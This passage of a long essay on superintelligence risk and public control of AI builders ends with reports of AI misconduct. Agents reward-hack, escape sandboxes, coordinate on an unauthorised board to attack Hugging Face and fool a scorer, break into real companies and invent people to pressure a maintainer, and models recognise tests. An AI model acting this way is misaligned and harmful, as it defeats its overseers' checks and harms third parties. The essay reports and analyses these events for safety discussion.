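Kraus thinks this may be the best reason for optimism. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times human speed. In one year they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work. Clymer concedes that this figure may overstate the benefit if each discovery depends on the one before it, since the same year would contain only ten years of consecutive thought.

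In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI system able to solve the problem would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. They add in the supplement that humans can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A developer trying hard to be careful could reject every proposal in which it finds a flaw and still accept one whose flaw is too complicated for it to find.

Clymer thinks developers could avoid relying on a genius. They could start with a system they trust on research tasks that take a human expert a year, and ask it to build one they can trust on two-year tasks. Many copies of the weaker system could work together to grade the stronger one's work. The weaker system could also test the stronger one with questions about past events, withholding the answers. The stronger system would then help build its own successor, and so on, so that no system would ever have to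 align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

Critics in the comments reply that he assumes a trustworthy system, when getting one is the difficult part. One recalls an early experiment in which human graders rewarded a system because its simulated robot hand appeared to hold a ball, though it did not. A persuasive but mistaken alignment proposal could fool human evaluators in the same way.

As a hypothetical example, if each of ten generations has a 95 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and one failure ruins everything after it, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. At 99 per cent per generation, the chance is about 90 per cent. Clymer hopes for better odds because he thinks partly aligned systems can build more fully aligned ones, so later generations could correct earlier mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a misaligned system would build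 a successor to serve its own ends.

A critic of *The Problem*, MIRI's own summary of its case, raised the related objection that if systems with roughly human abilities existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones, people would build the superhuman systems in a very different world, with the earlier systems to help. A defender of the summary agreed with the critic on most major points and became more inclined to rewrite it.

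The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that present alignment work may not be enough, but asks how anyone can be so confident that it will still not be enough with AI help and extra time. In response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, he gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a risk of AI takeover that is high but not extremely high. He favours many partial measures, including ways to slow down an intelligence explosion. Another commenter asks how anyone can be confident that the work will be enough.

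MacAskill's question is a good reply to the claim that everyone will almost certainly die, because Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that practically every plan will fail. It is a poor reply to the claim that nobody should build superintelligence yet, since they need only show that nobody has good grounds for thinking a plan will work.

### Why a good person would decline

If all three premises are true, a well-meaning builder would be about as dangerous as a greedy one, but only once both had decided to build. Character could matter enormously before that decision, because someone who believed the premises and cared about everyone affected would refuse to build something that was almost certain to kill them.

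Good motives wouldn't be enough if decision-makers didn't believe the technology was dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against scaling up AI systems before he joined OpenAI. All three went ahead. They may have cared about humanity as much as Yudkowsky and Soares did but disagreed about the technology, so Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to judge the technology instead of the executives.

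If the argument's premises are true, a good builder cannot justify building superintelligence by saying that someone worse will build it if he refuses. Both would produce the same result, so he would save nobody by going first and might bring the disaster forward. His justification makes sense only if he thinks his own care would substantially improve the odds, which means rejecting at least part of the argument.

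One person's refusal wouldn't save anybody either if others continued. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt, which they say "might not even be all that hard". They think the main obstacle is that world leaders haven't recognised the danger. According to Kraus, they propose a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips worldwide and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares argued for cooperation between the United States, China and other countries.

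They don't want those countries to build superintelligence together. They argue that even a conscientious international regulator probably couldn't tell when an impressive body of evidence was still inadequate, just as few regulators would have rejected Newton's physics because of Mercury's orbit. This is a serious objection to relying on good governments to build superintelligence, although governments would still have to enforce the halt.

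Opponents often ask what China would do. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the answer of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a treaty that includes China. PauseAI says China should want this too, if the treaty has sufficient enforcement and guarantees that other countries will stop. That is plausible if Chinese leaders also fear superintelligence, but much less so if they think the treaty is meant to preserve an American lead.

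MacAskill worries that people who believe only a decades-long ban can save them will give up. He describes someone who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety but dismissed the field because he thought it meant stopping AI, which he believed would never happen. This is a single anecdote, and it concerns the argument's effects rather than its truth. Still, a good decision-maker who thought a halt unlikely would have reason to support partial measures as well.

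### What would test the claim about wants

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among critiques of the book. The charge that the argument is unfalsifiable has some force, because if no test on a weaker system can show what a superintelligence will do, no good result today could refute the whole argument. But people can test whether developers can choose the goals of present systems.

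Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change his opponents' expectations. One commenter wanted models that almost never failed at alignment tasks within their abilities, with no deleted codebases and no lies in their written reasoning. They would also have been impressed if people fully understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Another commenter warned against treating a falling failure rate as progress in itself. One reason for that caution, given by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that a system that recognises a test may hide the behaviour its overseers are looking for.

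Convincing evidence against their claim would therefore require a developer to state, before training, what a system would want. Outsiders would then have to find that the system acted accordingly in situations very unlike its training, where it could gain by acting differently and had no sign that anyone was watching. The result would also have to hold for successive, more capable models. The claim would gain support if unwanted goals kept returning after developers tried to remove them, especially if more capable models hid them better.

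## The case for public control over the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop superintelligence because nobody knows how to build it safely. Even if somebody did know, there would still be reasons for public control, including consent. If a company builds a superintelligence and it goes wrong, people who never used the company's products or bought its shares may die with everyone else. We don't usually let people risk strangers' lives just because they have thought hard about it and mean well. An airline can't decide for itself that its planes are safe enough, even though its passengers have chosen to fly.

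The case for public control rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. A well-meaning builder can consult those people, but they have a real say only if they can refuse. Suppose a chief executive takes a 5 per cent risk of extinction because he expects enormous benefits. Even if the risk is worth taking and most people would agree with him, he has no right to make that decision for them.

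The principle also counts against national governments. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and a vote in Congress gives the other 96 per cent no more say than a vote by an AI company's board would. Future people can't vote anywhere. Voters may care less about both groups than about themselves, and elections don't force them to care more.

This is a good reason to doubt that any one government speaks for humanity, but a poor reason to prefer a company, which answers to even fewer people. Extinction would also kill the voters, so even a selfish electorate has a strong motive to avoid it, though the motive may not be strong enough. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a one in ten chance of extinction in return for a cure, ignoring everyone who might have lived later.

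Another reason for public control is that outsiders can't check whether a chief executive is virtuous, and a virtuous one can't guarantee that their successor will be. A law would still apply if the chief executive retired or the board replaced them. A company's owners can change too. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so it now has many owners who need not share its founders' aims.

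But laws don't always last either. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. An act of Congress is harder to undo than a presidential order, but voters can elect people who will repeal it. At least Trump revoked the order publicly, whereas a company can quietly weaken an internal rule.

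Public bodies can also bind every developer at once. In the invented example with five developers, one good developer barely reduced the total risk, while holding all five to the same standard cut it by about three-quarters. Amodei now makes this argument himself. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that he welcomed voluntary commitments but said that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public. A law covering every developer would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work. It would do much less about a careless developer in another country, unless governments agreed to enforce similar rules.

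### What each kind of control could stop

Public control can take at least four forms.

| Form of control | What it could stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block training or release | A model that fails a test or lacks required safeguards | Dangers that the tests don't reveal, and developers abroad |
| Publicly owned project | Risks that private owners would take for profit | The government's own mistakes and abuses, and any rival project that remains legal |
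| Ban until conditions are met | Any attempt within the law's reach, whatever the builder's motives | Secret or foreign projects, and systems just outside the legal definition |
| Public input into a model's values | Rules of behaviour that most people reject | Training that fails, and a developer that ignores the answers |

A regulator's power to block releases is most useful against carelessness. The regulator can stop a company from releasing a model that has failed a test or hasn't been tested properly. It will have more trouble with a system that passes every test because it can detect when it is being tested. Regulators also can't fill gaps in the science, although they may be more willing than the company to admit them.

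A publicly owned project would have no shareholders, but the government would then both build the system and judge whether it was safe. The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split up the agency in 1974, after critics had complained for years that promotion was getting in the way of safety. A public AI project would need a separate regulator that could stop it, which might be very difficult if the president thought the project was the only way to beat China.

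The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories included Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

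Both conditions are necessary because either could be met without the other. Scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe and the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people didn't want to live in a world that machines dominated. Or the public could want a system that most scientists thought would kill them. But the statement doesn't specify whose opinions count or how to measure them. It might include researchers at AI companies, many of whom would profit from a favourable answer. If consensus means near unanimity, a few sceptics could keep the ban in place for ever. This vagueness matters less while experts disagree as widely as Yudkowsky and Barak do, because they have no consensus under any reasonable definition.

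A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence to include both systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere.

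The definition describes what a system can do, and regulators might find that out only after someone had built it. The pause has a simpler trigger, which Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives as 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. Officials could estimate this number before training began, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the result. As methods improve, developers will be able to reach a given capability with fewer operations, so the department would have to keep lowering the limit.

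### Asking the public what a model should value

Two companies tried a milder form of public involvement in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a standard test. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to work out ways of consulting the public.

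The experiments had some influence. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from its consultation, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to Claude's rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own written rules and changed some of them. But both companies kept the final decision, and Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the much longer set of principles it published for Claude in January 2026.

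These consultations show that ordinary people can produce usable rules for a chatbot. But the consultations covered only how a model should behave, not whether the company should build more powerful ones. A participant who wanted Anthropic to stop could at best have influenced how its next model behaved.

### The law Amodei wants

In June Amodei asked for a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he compared this with the way governments regulate cars, aircraft and drugs. But an AI model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, because its developer may already be using it to do research or run internal systems. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei therefore proposed rules that begin earlier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Hot Air's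 *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) set out five of them:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found an unacceptable risk.
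3. Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without the required safety and security measures.

Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power. The thresholds would let the agency stop a model because it was too capable for the available safeguards, even if nobody had shown that it was about to cause harm. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that he also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for the damage they caused.

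The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it started work on its successor, and companies could still use the model for some safety work in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

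Outsiders could check such a rule fairly easily. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model (a short fingerprint computed from the numbers that make up the model). The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the required number of days had passed. An auditor who later found the model being used for other work could look up its hash and see when the wait began. This wouldn't catch a developer that ran a model without telling anyone, which is one reason to have evaluators on site.

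The wait would gain much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model of how quickly AI could progress to superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During each wait, research continued with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly worse than the one being held back.

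The figures depend on one speculative model, but the explanation is convincing. While it waits, a company loses only the difference between its new assistant and its old one. It would lose more in a much longer wait, such as the one in an AI Futures Project proposal, mentioned by annawang, to let only systems at least nine months old help with AI research. Amodei's agency could also lengthen the wait or use the thresholds to stop a model completely, so the law's effect would depend largely on how willing the agency was to use its powers.

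On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan, which proposed a limit on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that they didn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. They proposed tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate it differently. A legal limit would need a measure that worked for all of them.

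Both plans allow companies to build superintelligence eventually, but the Sanders and Casar bill does not. Casar replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei also wants a law, so the two disagree about whether it should ever allow anyone to build superintelligence.

### Do elected governments choose caution?

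The US federal government chose little public control over AI builders in 2026. In September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Few people have stated so plainly the hope that a good decision-maker will be enough. A White House framework from earlier that year proposed to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

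On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team and then an outside evaluator check the monitoring, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

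*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is legally voluntary, though Trump described it as morally binding. An elected president negotiated and signed it, but democratic control requires decisions that companies have to obey, and the accord mostly calls for them to monitor themselves more carefully. An executive order issued the same day also directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot in US government documents.

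Some states have done more. As Amodei pointed out in June when he asked for stronger rules, California and New York require frontier developers to test their models and to publish summaries of the results and frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also makes large developers report critical safety incidents. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation, which would matter little to a company with billions in revenue. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Disclosure can inform voters and embarrass a careless company, but it won't stop one that doesn't mind bad publicity.

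The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, make a company restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It might not cover a dangerous model that a company trained in California and used only for its own research.

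American policy may change soon. Republicans will lose their majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 January, according to The New Republic's *The “Bipartisan” Permitting Reform Bill Is a Surrender to Trump* (2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill that month, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports. However, Amodei's much milder proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

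Governments have some of the same reasons to hurry as companies, since each fears that a rival will build superintelligence first. They also have armies, which may want the technology whatever it does to the economy. But governments have slowed dangerous contests before. After testing hundreds of nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, partly because the public was frightened of fallout, though they continued underground. Elected governments sometimes choose caution, but often late and once voters can see the danger, and voters may not get such a warning about superintelligence.

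### What voters say they want

Polls suggest that Americans are more cautious about AI than their federal government. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about expert-level and superhuman AI. About 64 per cent said that developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute published the poll while campaigning for its proposed ban on superintelligence. The poll's wording also made caution seem to have no drawbacks, and few people would say they want a superhuman machine before anyone knows it is safe.

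A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Because the question involved a trade-off, this is better evidence that people will give something up for safety, although some of them may have been thinking about data security rather than extinction.

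Sanders cites even larger majorities. According to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs guardrails, 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies and 73 per cent worry that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But someone can worry about human survival and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they think China would ignore it.

People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. Landes reports that about 45 ballot measures on data centres went to local voters in the 2026 midterm elections, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The public can therefore stop AI companies from doing some things, but noise from a nearby data centre may influence people's votes more than a small chance of extinction.

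### Captured, ignorant or slow regulators

Even a public that wants caution has to rely on regulators to provide it, and regulators can come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. This is called regulatory capture. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to achieve it. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that start-ups can't, so strict rules may protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

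Critics also object to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Amodei says that the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. According to an argument that Hot Air reproduces, however, the draft defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set the line at 10²⁶. A threshold at one-hundredth of the frontier could burden many companies that pose little danger of building superintelligence. But the Sanders and Casar bill also uses 10²⁵ for its pause, and Sanders has no apparent interest in protecting Anthropic's profits.

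The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture explains Anthropic's campaign. According to UA.News, he thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely suspicious of the industry. Publicity has already had some effect, as one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws after the draft leaked in October.

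Capture could also make superintelligence either safer or more dangerous, depending on which rules incumbents get. If the rules keep newcomers out, customers may pay more, but fewer companies will be trying to build superintelligence. With the invented 10 per cent risk per developer, cutting the number of developers from five to three would lower the total risk from 41 to about 27 per cent, though it would also concentrate power. If the rules are too weak to restrain incumbents, the danger rises and the public may wrongly believe it is being managed. Someone worried about extinction should therefore fear weak rules more than barriers to newcomers, although Amodei's critics mostly accuse him of wanting the barriers.

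Officials' lack of expertise makes capture easier, because they have to learn about the technology from the people they regulate. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examine internal data and interview its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public would otherwise have had to take the company's word for this. But METR was there because Anthropic invited it, and only a law could make a less willing company give evaluators this access.

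Law is also slow. In his June essay Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Congress could avoid some of the delay by passing one law and letting an agency adjust the details, such as the length of the waiting period. That would give officials the broad discretion that worries Le Pogam, so courts and elected politicians would need the power to overrule them.

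Much would depend on whether companies could go ahead while the agency was deciding. If the government had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, a slow agency would let dangerous models through. If companies needed permission before training a model, a slow agency would hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones, which would cost money and delay cures.

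## Whether builders can make AI systems do what they intend

Public control can stop a company from releasing a bad system, but producing a good one depends on whether developers can make a model do what they intend. They can't write their intentions into the model directly. They have to train it on text and then on grades of its outputs, and it may not learn everything they intended. Tests may not show them what it failed to learn.

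### Text, grades and tests

Training starts with a very large collection of text. The model predicts each next word, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. The developer's intentions have little effect at this stage, except through the choice of text. The text includes textbooks and kind advice, but also frauds, threats and stories about rebellious machines. To predict all of it well, the model must learn to imitate both honest and dishonest writers.

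Developers then have the model attempt tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or a program that checks whether some code runs. A company can give the grader admirable principles to apply, but those principles affect the model only through the scores, so they won't discourage bad behaviour that the grader can't detect.

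OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a system that researchers trained a decade ago to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the system learned to hit the same few targets repeatedly and never finished. If a boat that finishes hits 20 targets and a boat that circles hits 100, training will favour circling. The system didn't do what the researchers wanted, even though nobody had bad motives and the training worked as designed.

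Such mistakes are harder to spot in modern training. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes an agent (a running copy of a model that can take actions) that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, earning a high score because the copy matched perfectly. In its written reasoning, it had asked whether this was allowed, then decided, "We just need solve. Fine."

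Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social network, but the trainers had given it no way to set the time. It took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. The trainers had only set a faulty task, but the model learned from the reward that it could succeed by breaking out of its limits.

This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI says that all current frontier language models do it. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. It points out that users often want an agent to find a clever shortcut, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to punish.

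A better understanding of what people want won't do much to stop models from cheating if training has rewarded something else. METR (2025) found that models cheated on its tests while aware that this went against what users wanted. Here and below, a model is "aware" of something if it wrote it in its reasoning.

Finally, the developer tests the model. Tests can reveal a failure only in situations that somebody thought to create, and only if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make its tests more realistic when it checked whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research, and it found no sabotage. The models couldn't reliably tell AISI's simulations of ordinary work from real work, but the scenarios that tested safety were still somewhat recognisable as tests. AISI adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage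 research only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. The models were from 2025, and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and is told to use only that flaw to obtain a secret string. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, got online and attacked Hugging Face.

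OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spend six days at the company investigating about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

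Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into the program. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier and passed.

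OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of them. In each run, Claude had to find a hidden flag on a fictional network. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

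The worst damage came from four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

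AISI had its own incident that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, all with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions did real harm.

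Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These counts don't give reliable failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

### Bad tests and bad conduct

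Mistakes by the people running these tests helped cause the incidents. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks it used (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. All three organisations had also switched off filters that protect the public versions of the models, to measure everything the models could do.

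A careful organisation can correct all of these mistakes, but AISI, which exists to be careful, still made some of them. KTVU reports that a faulty set-up in a test by Irregular also let a Meta model onto the internet, where it hacked another company. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered, and the company restarted its tests a few days later. Someone needed to pass on what the team had seen, and that didn't require better motives.

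The faulty tests explain how the agents reached real targets and partly why they went looking, but not why they carried on when they had reason to stop. OpenAI's instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw. According to METR, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. AISI also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

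In Anthropic's six runs, models reacted differently to signs that they were acting on real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

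Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models behaved best. But that evidence is a single run by a model the company doesn't plan to release, and the model had already broken in before it stopped. Six runs out of 141,006 also understates the failure rate, because most of the other runs never brought Claude into contact with a real system. In the six that did, Claude stopped once.

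Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the Mythos 5 run if the model really thought it was in a simulation, though Anthropic says that even there the lengths it went to "fall short of ideal behavior". It does not fit the Opus 4.7 runs well. The company has since become less confident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, and later retreated from this. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic disclosed another break-in in September and admitted that its models had been willing to do harm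 to finish their tasks.

### Where the conduct came from

OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the attack. During one training run, the model had increasingly probed the systems around it and shared data with other agents without permission. Training had sometimes rewarded both behaviors. If OpenAI is right, a developer can unintentionally train a model that attacks other companies. The company trained a persistent problem-solver on millions of tasks, some of them faulty, and rewarded whatever worked.

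This explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI, and METR's agreement with the company didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. It also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their chance of passing to help the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. They ran risky experiments that could ruin their own attempts, or ended their runs early, to collect information about the scorer for the rest. One researcher told METR that the models' training in teamwork might account for this. OpenAI teaches them to share work through an official tool, and they may have learned to cooperate with any agent they met.

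OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is more worrying than a boat going in circles, because access is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to seek power for the same reason. But the agents were still trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no sign in its incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

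### Evidence that alignment is improving

Anthropic also has some of the best evidence that developers can correct a model's behaviour when they know what to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work themselves. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, checking the scores and trying again.

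The score for each safety test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new training had covered:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect score, would have covered 75 per cent of the distance. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, so they could not do well by succeeding on some tests and neglecting another. A method that covered 90 per cent of the distance on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

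The best methods covered between 26 and 96 per cent of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly reduced the bad behaviour in long simulated conversations designed to provoke it. This is evidence that developers have some control over how a model turns out.

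The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it looks. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents covered 85 per cent of the distance on deception, while six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. But Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The researchers also had at most eight hours and could not see how their ideas performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

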